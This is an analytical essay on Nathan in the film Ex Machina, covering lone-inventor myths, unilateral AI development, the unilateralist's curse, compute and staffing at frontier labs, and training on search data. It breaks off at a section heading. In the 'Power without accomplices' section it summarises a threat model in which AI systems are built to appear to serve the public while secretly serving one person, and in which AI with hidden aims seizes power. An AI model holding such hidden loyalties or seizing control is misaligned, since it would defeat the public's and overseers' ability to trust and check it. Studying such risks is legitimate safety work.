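Respondents who think AI scientists are capable but likely to set off something they didn't intend hold a view like the one in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, but they didn't necessarily get it from her or from Garland. The researchers measured exposure to news and social media but not to films. In 2025, that exposure and political ideology together explained only about 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI scientists. The researchers also didn't ask whether respondents think AI scientists work alone, the belief that Nathan is supposed to spread.

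Films may influence the people who build AI more than they influence the public. Cave argues in the university's announcement that Elon Musk and other influential technologists have deliberately modelled "genius" personas on characters such as Iron Man. If he is right, founders can present themselves as lone inventors while employing thousands of engineers.

### The case for a small cast

The simplest defence of Nathan's solitude is that the film needs it. In a *Variety* review that Booker Horror quotes, Guy Lodge called *Ex Machina* a "sleek, spare chamber piece", meaning a drama with a few characters in a confined space. Caleb has to decide for himself whether to trust Nathan or Ava, and a team of engineers would give him someone else to ask. Garland also had a small budget. These are good reasons to leave the engineers out, but they don't make the portrayal more accurate.

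A more ambitious defence is that Garland uses the lone genius to criticise the idea of one. Nathan needs an outsider to test his work, cannot stop the power cuts, and misses the change Caleb has made to the doors. He has nobody to point out his mistakes because he chose to isolate himself. On this view, viewers who admire him have misread the film.

A complaint from experts who took part in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* partly supports this defence. They associated popular stories about AI with evil machines and "invisible programmers", so that the machine seems to come from nowhere. Garland at least puts a maker on screen and holds him responsible for what he does to his machines, though he does this by leaving Blue Book's other programmers out of sight.

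But this defence does not separate Nathan from the tradition, because Victor Frankenstein also comes to a bad end, and readers have still remembered him for two centuries as the man who created life. Lodge thought Isaac's "petulant brilliance" finally made Nathan a tragic figure, a reading that depends on Nathan having been brilliant. The film shows Nathan's poor judgement and bad treatment of others, but it gives no reason to doubt his ability as an inventor, since Ava works well enough to beat him. Robbins's theory would also deny him credit for the invention, but viewers have to bring that theory to the film themselves.

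## Nathan as a warning about building AI alone and unchecked

If Nathan is as able as he seems, his isolation is dangerous as well as unrealistic. He is building something he expects to replace humanity, and nobody else has a say in it. On this reading, the film is a warning against unilateral development, in which one person or group builds a system that affects everyone without anyone else's agreement.

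Few critics seem to have argued at length that Nathan is a warning about building AI alone and unchecked. Garland came closest when he told Time Out that great power without checks and balances had never turned out well in human history. But he was talking about technology companies, so most of the evidence for this reading has to come from the film.

The best evidence is what Nathan says when Caleb is upset about the plan to wipe Ava's memories. Nathan tells Caleb to feel bad for himself instead, and says that AIs will one day look back on people the way people now look at fossil skeletons in Africa, as upright apes with crude tools, "all set for extinction". The two men are drinking, and in the Scraps from the Loft transcript Caleb offers him a refill soon afterwards, so some of this may be bravado. But if Nathan means it, he has made a choice for the whole species and told one employee,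 who has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

Garland finds the same prospect hopeful. He told Robinson (2015), in *Alex Garland is fine with not having answers for Ex Machina's questions*, that AIs might be the only part of humanity to survive, and compared them to children, who parents hope will outlive them. He also said in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that sentient machines would have rights and that people shouldn't try to control them. So he doesn't see Ava's escape as the disaster. Nathan is still a warning, because he does plenty of harm before she gets out. Someone could also share Garland's hopes for AI and still object to Nathan pursuing them on everyone's behalf.

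### "When", not "if"

Nathan does have a defence. When Caleb asks why he made Ava, he replies by asking whether Caleb wouldn't do the same if he could. Caleb isn't sure and presses him. Nathan then says that strong AI was always coming and that the only variable was "when", not "if", which is why he doesn't see Ava as a decision. The argument needs a couple of steps that he leaves unspoken:

1. Strong AI was bound to arrive sooner or later.
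2. Nobody decides whether an inevitable thing happens.
3. Making Ava was simply the arrival of strong AI.
4. So nobody decided to make Ava.

The claim that making Ava was simply the arrival of strong AI is weak. Even if someone was bound to build such a machine eventually, Nathan didn't have to build one when he did, give it a woman's body and lock it in a glass room. He is responsible for those choices, just as a murderer is responsible for killing someone who would have died eventually anyway.

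If AI was inevitable and only its date was open, as Nathan argues, then he helped to choose that date, and a later one might have given other people time to prepare. Inevitability also doesn't settle who should build the machine, or who should be able to inspect the work and stop it. People who know that something dangerous is coming have more reason to agree on safeguards, just as people on a flood plain have more reason to build flood defences.

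A better defence would be that someone worse was about to build AI first. Nathan never says this, and he describes his competitors in the search business as fixated on shopping and social media, which suggests that none of them was racing him.

Nathan may have a deeper reason for denying that creating Ava was a decision. In front of a Jackson Pollock painting, he tells Caleb that it is hard to find any human action that isn't automatic, from breathing to falling in love. He gets Caleb to agree that Pollock would never have made a mark if he had needed to know exactly why he was making it. This is the best argument in the film for acting without prior approval, because a lot of worthwhile work would stop if people had to justify every step in advance. But it suits painting better than building an AI, since a failed painting wastes only the canvas. It would also excuse Caleb for stealing Nathan's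 keycard if it excused Nathan for creating Ava.

Garland accepts much of Nathan's starting point. He told the Washington Free Beacon that when people can do something, they typically do it. He told Scientific American that it was therefore better to set aside whether anyone should create sentient machines and deal with the consequences. In the same interview, he repeated that powerful companies need watching. He saw no conflict between these two opinions, and there isn't one. But he may have given up too quickly on asking whether the machines should be built, because if people can delay a project, it is still worth asking whether they should.

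### What colleagues would have told him

Garland thought isolation had made Nathan dangerous. When he compared Nathan to Conrad's Kurtz, he added that "eccentric" sounds cutesy but can mean something dangerous and mad. Grantland's *The Fastest Mouth in the West* likewise calls Nathan a "bro-talking Colonel Kurtz". It also casts him as the film's one auteur, a label that critics give to directors they treat as the sole author of a film and that Garland refuses for himself.

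Most of what goes wrong can be explained without madness, though. Nathan makes ordinary mistakes of the kind that colleagues catch. He won't let the installers back in to find out why the power keeps failing, although an electrician free to inspect the whole building might have traced the overload to the plates on which Ava charges her batteries. He eventually sets up a battery-powered camera to see what happens during the power cuts, but only after Ava has had the chance to turn Caleb against him. He has also built a house whose bedrooms lock when the power fails, which no fire inspector would have allowed.

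Caleb is the closest thing Nathan has to a colleague. On the second morning, Caleb objects that testing Ava through conversation is a closed loop. He says that playing chess against a computer shows whether it makes good moves, but not whether it knows what chess is. Nathan tells him to lay off the textbook approach and give simple answers to simple questions. Nathan has understood the point, because he brings it up again on the last night, this time to make Caleb doubt Ava's feelings. When Caleb asks whether Nathan programmed Ava to flirt, Nathan tells Caleb he is becoming annoying.

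Garland regretted not having properly checked the science in his earlier film *Sunshine* (2007), and the experience taught him to want criticism. He told Robinson that he showed the *Ex Machina* script to several people and asked them to test it and tell him if it was wrong. Nathan has a good answer to Caleb's first objection only because one of these readers had already raised it with Garland, pointing out that a Turing test needs blind controls. Garland responded by writing the speech about Ava being past that stage.

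Having colleagues would still not amount to oversight. Garland was free to ignore his advisers, and Nathan could have fired any colleagues who objected. In *Devs*, Garland gave a founder a whole team of programmers, and the founder's head of security still killed a man to protect the project. Working with others might have made Nathan saner and his doors safer, but someone would also have needed the authority to let Jade out.

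### One decision-maker or ten

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyzes what happens when several people can each do something that affects everyone. Suppose ten scientists could each release a new organism, and releasing it would do more harm than good. None of them knows this for certain, so each makes an independent estimate and goes ahead only if the release seems beneficial.

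If each scientist has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking the release is a good idea, each has a 90% chance of holding back. The organism stays in the laboratory only if all ten hold back. The chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that someone releases it is about 65%. For n people, the chance of release is 1 − 0.9^n, or 10% for one person, 19% for two and 41% for five.

Bostrom and his co-authors named this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic person decides for everyone, and in a larger group that person is likely to be further from the truth. This happens even though nobody in the example is selfish or reckless, and the scientists' estimates are no more likely to be too high than too low. In the paper's model, when the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it, the risk that someone goes ahead reaches about 50% with only four people. Bostrom and his co-authors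 recommend that people in this position talk to each other, hold a vote, follow existing rules or, failing that, act only when the benefits look much larger than they would normally require.

The unilateralist's curse doesn't describe Nathan very well, because no one else in the film is in a position to build Ava. For one person, the formula gives 10%, which is just the risk that he is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that the tallest person in the group always decides. This would lift the curse, because only one person's judgement would count, but it wouldn't protect anyone from that person's errors. Nathan is in the position of the tallest person. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone is trying to do good, which may not be true of Nathan, who never says whom Ava will benefit.

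Nathan has no one whose disagreement could stop him. Suppose he would wrongly approve a harmful project 10% of the time, and he needed the agreement of another person with the same error rate. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve a harmful project only 1% of the time. An admirer who thought like Nathan would help much less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. The drawback is that either person could block a good project. If each wrongly rejects good projects 10% of the time, again independently, at least one will do so 19% of the time. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" compares this reverse form of the curse to the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

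The film does contain something like the curse, but Caleb brings it about. At first only Nathan can let Ava out. Once Caleb gets into the computer, either man can, so only one of them has to think it's a good idea. Caleb consults only Ava. Whether he is wrong to free her depends on what people owe a machine like her, but he certainly misjudges what she will do to him.

The curse also lends some support to Nathan's claim that strong AI is inevitable. If enough people become able to build it, and each might wrongly judge it safe, then someone will almost certainly build it. But that would happen because each person decided separately, and they could change the outcome by making the decision jointly.

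Nathan might reply that progress depends on people who don't ask permission. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks seem to have done much good, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites this admission against them. One maverick Bostrom and colleagues mention is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his peers with access presumably thought he shouldn't. But Ellsberg acted alone so that the public could judge the war for itself, while Nathan lets nobody judge Ava except a man he has chosen and deceived.

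### The destroyer of worlds

Caleb answers the speech about extinction by quoting "I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds." Nathan credits him with the line, and Caleb explains that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer said it after he made the atomic bomb. Chris Heckmann, in StudioBinder's *Ex Machina Script PDF Download*, takes this to mean that Nathan will doom humanity with AI as Oppenheimer doomed it with the bomb. He points out that Nathan, very drunk, goes on to call his work "Promethean", after the figure in Greek myth who made people from clay and stole fire from the gods. In the script, Nathan then names the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture that Oppenheimer was quoting, so he probably recognised the line when Caleb said it.

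When Caleb says that Oppenheimer made the atomic bomb, he credits one man with an enormous undertaking, much as Nathan credits himself with Ava. Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, which was part of the Manhattan Project. That American government programme employed more than 100,000 people under an army general, who answered to civilian superiors. Oppenheimer therefore did not invent or control the bomb alone.

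Garland told Scientific American that the film draws a parallel between AI, the bomb and nuclear power, though he added that he rather likes nuclear power. The comparison works as a comment on how dangerous an invention can be. It is poor evidence that the danger comes from working alone, because a programme with thousands of scientists and a chain of command built the bombs that destroyed two cities.

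Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist whose story Bostrom and colleagues tell, is a better comparison for Nathan. In 1939, he realised that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he told no one, although he correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He had much better grounds than Nathan for thinking that the technology would be built anyway, and he had a real enemy.

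Even so, he left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His departure didn't stop the work, but he could at least stop taking part in it, which nobody who works with Nathan is free to do.

### Power without accomplices

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse to help him. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint and let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. A leader might replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project might build systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve him, and have them pass that loyalty on to the systems they design. A few people might also keep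 for themselves an AI better than any human expert at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Nathan has already arranged his household along these lines, though he shows no interest in governing a country and one android in a glass room is far from an army. Kyoko cooks, cleans and, he believes, can't repeat anything she hears. A human housekeeper who had watched Jade beat her arms to pieces might have resigned or called the police. If Nathan really can switch on the microphones and cameras in the world's phones, he also has a power over people outside the house that most governments don't have.

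Forethought's argument is a forecast about AI systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when the report came out, and some of it depends on armies and governments handing their work over to machines. It helps explain why one person's control over an AI could matter to people who never go near him. Until now, anyone who wanted that much power has needed many others to cooperate.

Kyoko also shows what could go wrong with such a plan when she stabs Nathan in the back as he struggles with Ava, the android he knows to be dangerous. The Forethought researchers accept that the AI systems used in a coup might have hidden aims and later seize power for themselves. In the LessWrong forum discussion *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter thought a human coup would make such a takeover much easier, because the person behind the coup would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control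 it.

### The case for secrecy

Nathan's secrecy isn't obviously wrong. If he published his methods, many more people could build androids, which might be worse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary team of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the team think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one member mentions it at a conference. They also describe how the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published their findings in the late 1970s. In both cases, acting against everyone else's judgement means disclosing the information.

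*The Progressive*'s staff had a serious reason for publishing, since they believed that secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. Their complaint applies to Nathan too, because the rules that keep his designs from people who might misuse them also keep anyone from finding out what he does to his androids.

People can share a secret with an inspector without making it public. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers. They settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Early this century, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers that might help someone make a biological weapon, and to take outside advice before publishing them. Nathan could similarly have shown Ava to a few qualified people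 and given them the power to stop him. Instead, he has Caleb sign a nondisclosure agreement that subjects only Caleb to inspection.

Nathan also doesn't claim to be protecting anyone. He talks about trade secrets and looks forward to the day "when we get to tell the story". While persuading Caleb to sign, he says that if Caleb refuses, he will find out in about a year what he missed, so Nathan apparently plans to announce Ava fairly soon. His secrecy seems more like preparation for a product launch than an attempt to contain dangerous knowledge.

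Nathan's secrecy causes another problem after his death. Caleb's colleagues think he is enjoying a prize he won in a lottery, and Nathan never let the pilot near the building. When Ava walks out to the helicopter, Caleb is the only person who could warn anyone about her, and he is locked inside.

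## Could one person build such a machine?

The danger Nathan poses depends on whether one man could do what he does. Nobody has built a machine like Ava, so the closest comparison is with frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models can hold a conversation and write software, but Nathan also built Ava a body. The comparison is fairer to him if it leaves out the body and considers only what it takes to make the mind.

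### The people at a frontier lab

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* takes both figures from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026). That number is less certain because it comes from two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, and Reuters could not verify it. The byline of Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is "Gemini Team, Google".

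These totals include people who don't build the models, such as salespeople, lawyers and customer support staff. Nathan doesn't need them because he has no customers for Ava. But if only one in ten Anthropic employees worked on the models, that would still be 530 people doing what Nathan does alone.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two broad categories of work. One is engineering, which includes writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the model's training. Training a language model means feeding it a vast amount of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts what comes next well. Before that can start, people have to collect the text and remove duplicates and rubbish. Researchers test ideas on small models to decide which deserve a full training run. Afterwards, testers look for mistakes and dangerous abilities, while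 security staff try to stop anyone from stealing the weights.

Other employees get the chips and keep them working. If each chip broke down once every five years, a group of 40,000 would have about 22 breakdowns a day, and a single breakdown can interrupt a calculation that thousands of other chips are sharing.

A very able person might learn to do any of these jobs, but many of them have to be done at the same time, and Nathan spends a good part of the week drunk or hung over. He also handles his own security, and a guest manages to take his keycard.

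Anthropic has 5,300 employees and still relies on suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and the chip designer AMD, whose workers aren't counted in that total. It has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A lone inventor would need suppliers too, as Nathan's crates of parts suggest.

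A founder can still hire people without giving up power. After the share sale, Anthropic's seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### The chips and the electricity

Talent can make up for a shortage of staff more easily than for a shortage of computing power. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, the largest training estimate it had published as of September 2025.

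Nvidia's H100, a chip that many labs have used for training, can manage roughly 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend a lot of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that:

- One chip performs 0.4 × 10^15, or 4 × 10^14, operations a second.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one chip performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations a year.
- Dividing 5 × 10^26 by 1.26 × 10^22 gives about 40,000 chips running for a whole year.

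Those chips need about 60 megawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment. That would supply about 50,000 average American homes, which each use around 1.2 kilowatts averaged over a year. Nathan's house is bigger than most and has its own generators. If he could draw a hundred times as much power as an ordinary household, he could run 80 chips, and the calculation would take about 500 years.

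The sum is only a rough guide to what Nathan would need. It leaves out the trial runs before the final one, and nobody knows whether a mind like Ava's would take more or fewer operations than Grok 4. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. Anthropic calls these savings "compute multipliers" and regards them as one of its biggest structural advantages, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). But to train a model of Grok 4's size on 80 chips within a year, Nathan would have to cut the operations to one five-hundredth.

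Nathan could have trained Ava on Blue Book's computers and used the house only for building and testing her. The company must have enormous data centres to handle so many of the world's searches, and Nathan tells Caleb that the walls of the house contain enough fibre-optic cable to reach the moon and lasso it.

This is probably the most realistic version of the story, but it makes Nathan less of a loner. Blue Book's technicians would have to keep 40,000 chips running for a year on a job that nobody could explain to them. They might well do it, since he is the boss and they don't need to know its purpose, but they would still be doing some of the work of making Ava.

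Garland avoids the problem by inventing a material. Nathan says he had to get away from circuitry, and he calls Ava's gel brain "wetware". Since the gel doesn't exist, nobody can work out how much electricity it would need, and a calculation based on Nvidia's chips doesn't apply to it.

The idea isn't absurd, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts. In its first 20 years, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, as much as an average American home uses in four months. The training run in the example would use about 150,000 times as much energy as the brain does in those 20 years. An ordinary house could easily power a mind if somebody knew how to build one that worked like a brain.

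### The case for a very small team

One argument that a single person could build an AGI starts from the brain, which proves that general intelligence doesn't have to use much power. The instructions for growing a brain also have to fit in the human genome, which has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes. That is smaller than many video games, and a lot of it has nothing to do with the brain.

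The genome is far too small to contain everything an adult knows, so people must learn nearly all of what they know. This suggests that a fairly compact learning method can work on very little power. Perhaps the labs need thousands of employees and tens of megawatts only because they haven't found such a method. If so, one person might find it first and build the machine without that many people or that much power.

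But a short set of instructions can be very hard to find, like the combination to a safe. The human brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, through an immense number of animals, and that process may be the real equivalent of a lab's training run. The genome also works only inside a living cell that can already read it. And a newborn's brain can't do much for years, during which parents and teachers do a great deal of work, much of it unpaid.

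These objections make a lone discovery less likely without ruling it out. People have solved very hard problems almost alone. Andrew Wiles, a British mathematician, worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret. He built on other mathematicians' published work, as any inventor of AI would build on published research.

The proof Wiles announced in 1993 had a serious gap that he hadn't noticed. A colleague checking the manuscript raised the problem, and Wiles needed another year and the help of a former student, Richard Taylor, to fix it. Mathematics is also unusually easy to do alone, because mathematicians can do most of it on paper. Someone with an idea about how machines might learn has to try it on a machine, and usually has to try many other ideas that fail.

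Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the company that most resembles Nathan's project. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 after leaving his role as OpenAI's chief scientist. It aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. In 2025 it had about 20 employees, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. SSI discouraged employees from mentioning the company on LinkedIn, and job candidates had to put their phones in a signal-blocking Faraday cage before interviews at its offices. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one his old colleagues at OpenAI were on.

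SSI is the best real example of people with money and expertise betting on a small team. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that it had more than 50 employees by August 2026. That is about 1% of Anthropic's staff. SSI had raised $7 billion, or about $140 million per employee, from investors including the chipmaker Nvidia. Even with so few employees, it needs a great many chips, and in July SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that it was getting some of Nvidia's latest hardware.

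It is much harder to say whether SSI's approach works. In August, one of its investors, Gavin Baker, said it would launch its first model within days. Globes also cited unnamed experts who believed the model could change its own weights while reading a document. Most models' weights stay fixed after training, so this would be an advance, and it would suggest a small team had found something the big labs had missed. But Baker has money in the company, and anonymous experts are poor evidence for a breakthrough.

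SSI has also grown, even though Sutskever has more reason than most people to believe in a small team. Globes' *SSI exec leaves to found AI startup in Tel Aviv* reports that the company has lost its first chief executive, Daniel Gross, who went to Meta, and a senior engineer, Shahar Papini. Sutskever took over from Gross and SSI carried on. Nathan has no one to replace him and keeps Ava's workings to himself, so a bad fall on one of his mountain walks could have ended the project.

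### Can AI replace the staff?

An inventor might not need employees if machines could do their jobs. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to share filing figures cited in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. From July through September, the company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced that rating with its own models, and people still supervised the work.

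Readers have good reason to be cautious about the code figures. Infobae points out that Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution" or explain how much of Claude's code goes into use without human corrections. The company admits that no outsider has verified several of its internal measurements. It also sells Claude as a programming tool, so it benefits from appearing satisfied with Claude's work.

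Even if the figures are right, Anthropic's headcount still rose more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026. The company spent $4.8 billion on personnel in the first nine months of that year, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Some of that money went on sales and other jobs that Nathan could skip, but Anthropic would hardly pay so much to keep its engineers if it could do without them.

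Part of the explanation is that somebody has to check what Claude writes. Human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, which connects this with Amdahl's law. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked out how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a machine does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

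1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI did 90% of a lab's work 45 times as fast. The whole job would go only about 8.3 times as fast, because people would still be doing the other 10% at their usual speed. Even if the AI's share took no time at all, the whole job would go only ten times as fast.

The same reasoning applies to staff. If AI did 90% of the work at a lab of 5,300 people, the lab would still need 530. To get down to one person, AI would have to do about 99.98% of the work. Writing 90% of the code amounts to less than 90% of the work, because code is only part of the job.

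Anthropic has imagined a future in which AI makes people far more productive but they still decide what to do. In this scenario, according to The Decoder, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At those ratios, between about five and 53 people could do the work of Anthropic's present workforce. A team of five is much closer to Nathan working alone than to a frontier lab, though this forecast comes from a company that sells the AI.

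### What the machines still get wrong

Counting lines of code also doesn't show whether AI can do the hardest part of Nathan's work, which is deciding what to try and noticing when it has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central questions of two AI papers to AI agents, which are programs that can carry out long tasks on their own. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

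The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for running experiments, and web access. The people who wrote the original papers then marked the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed badly. The reviewers gave one 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like those of the original researchers, then dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never changed direction much after that.

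The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem probably wasn't unique to Claude. But labs have since released stronger models, and the researchers plan more tests with some of them.

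AI-written research has done better elsewhere. In 2025, an AI system produced three papers for a workshop at a machine learning conference, and one scored high enough for the organisers to accept it. Kirgis and colleagues don't find such successes very convincing, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in. They also cite experiments in which a leading AI conference sent the same papers to two separate committees. A second round of reviews would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

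AI agents are much better at tasks with an automatic score, such as making a small language model train faster. They can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that improve the score. Nathan wants to know whether Ava has a mind. No automatic test can determine that, so he has to bring in Caleb.

It would suit Nathan to supply the judgement while agents did the engineering, and a gifted researcher working this way could get much further than one working alone. He would still have to read everything the agents produced and spot their mistakes, though he isn't very good at spotting his own.

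Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks individuals will soon be able to do far more. At a conference in December 2026, he said people would be able to build ideas that would once have taken a full team years, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He shared the stage with the head of Amazon's cloud business, which sells access to OpenAI's models, so he had a commercial reason to be enthusiastic. A person who built an AI with rented AI agents would also rely on the thousands of people who had made them.

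One person working with AI agents would have trouble building such a machine first, because the labs have the same agents, more people and far more chips, and are using them to go faster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi describes "closing the loop", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as the company's core business plan. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. One person with good agents might eventually build what a lab had built a few years earlier, but Nathan is supposed to be ahead of everyone.

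In the film, Nathan does have one advantage over the labs. He has been making intelligent androids for some time, apparently before anyone else could, and they might have helped him with the next model. But he locked them up or had them do housework, and nothing in the film suggests that he ever asked for their help.

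## What search records can teach a machine

Nathan also theorizes that searches reveal how people think. If he is right, any company that handles most of the world's searches already owns the main thing it needs to build a mind.

### What a search log holds

A search engine can record the words a person types, the time, the results it offered, which ones the person clicked and how soon they came back. Suppose someone searches for "knee pain running" at 11.14 one night, opens a page, returns after eight seconds and types "pain outside of knee running". Five minutes later they search for "physio near me". Search engineers call the second query a reformulation. Reformulations are the best evidence for Nathan's claim because they show someone rejecting an answer and asking a more specific question. Books and articles rarely show this because writers delete their false starts.

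But the log leaves out what happened between the queries. The runner may have recognised an injury from a description, got bored with reading, or been searching on a friend's behalf, and the log would look the same in each case. It also leaves out speech and faces, which Nathan had to take from phones, and any thinking people do without looking something up.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, an article about data in the film, Murphy finds some real precedent for Nathan's breakthrough in Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson had access to more than 200 million pages of data, including all of Wikipedia. That is a precedent for using a lot of data, but people wrote Wikipedia for others to read, whereas Nathan used records of what people looked up.

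### Predicting the next word

Language models also learn mostly from what people have written. Their basic training repeats a simple exercise:

1. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The model receives the beginning of a passage and gives every token it knows a probability of coming next.
3. The software checks which token really came next and works out a penalty, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token.
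4. It adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the penalty smaller, then moves on.

A model might have to predict the word that follows "She filled the kettle and made a cup of". If it gives "tea" a probability of 20% and the next word is "tea", the penalty is 1.61. At 80%, the penalty would be 0.22. *Language models and psychological sciences* calls this self-supervised learning. Nobody has to label the answers, because the text already contains them.

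The exercise teaches a model more than common phrases. The model will complete "17 × 24 =" more accurately if it can multiply, and it will continue an argument better if it can follow the reasoning. Published writing is good material because people often set out their reasoning in order so that strangers can follow it. Code is useful for similar reasons, and a computer can also run it to check whether it works. Labs then pay people to write sample answers and to choose the better of two replies, and use those choices to make the model more helpful.

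A lab could run the same exercise on search logs. The model would learn that people who search for knee pain often look for a physiotherapist next, which would help it suggest searches. But most queries are a few words long and contain no argument to follow.

Nathan had better material than the searches he boasts about, though he never mentions it. A search engine needs an index of the web's pages, and to make one, Blue Book would have had to copy an enormous amount of what people had published.

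Garland was right that AI could be built from the by-products of a consumer service. People wrote reviews, forum posts and encyclopedia entries for one another, and AI companies later trained models on them. One of Ava's lines also fits a language model. When Caleb asks when she learned to speak, she says she always knew how, and finds that strange. A language model can also talk from its first conversation, because it was trained beforehand. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since Caleb replies with a theory about human infants.

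The film didn't anticipate how little of this material a company would need to own. OpenAI had no search engine when it launched ChatGPT, and neither did Anthropic when it launched Claude. They could collect public writing from the web without asking the writers, some of whom objected. By July 2025, thirteen authors had sued Meta, and The New York Times (2025) noted in a report on AI and psychology that it was suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

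### Ten million choices

The nearest thing to a test of Nathan's idea uses records of what people did in psychology experiments. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In some, volunteers chose between slot machines with different payouts, and in others they steered spaceships in search of treasure. The researchers wrote out each person's session in ordinary language and called the collection Psych-101.

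They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, further on Psych-101. The training worked as described above, except that only the human choices counted towards the penalty. The resulting model, Centaur, is tuned to guess what a person will do next.

To test Centaur, Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. Centaur's average penalty on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for untuned Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Converted back from logarithms, these penalties mean that Centaur typically gave a 64% chance to the choice a person made, against 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. The gap is modest, but Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its predictions also held up under some changes that weren't in its training data, such as replacing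 the spaceship with a magic carpet.

Centaur supports part of what Nathan says, because records of behaviour did teach a machine to predict people better. However, it was built on Llama, which Meta had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, roughly 60,000 times as many as Psych-101 contains. Before seeing any of the experiments, Llama predicted people's behaviour almost as well as the specialised models. Binz and colleagues left its weights unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Most of Centaur's ability to predict people came from ordinary text, and the behavioural data improved it.

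### Does Centaur know how people think?

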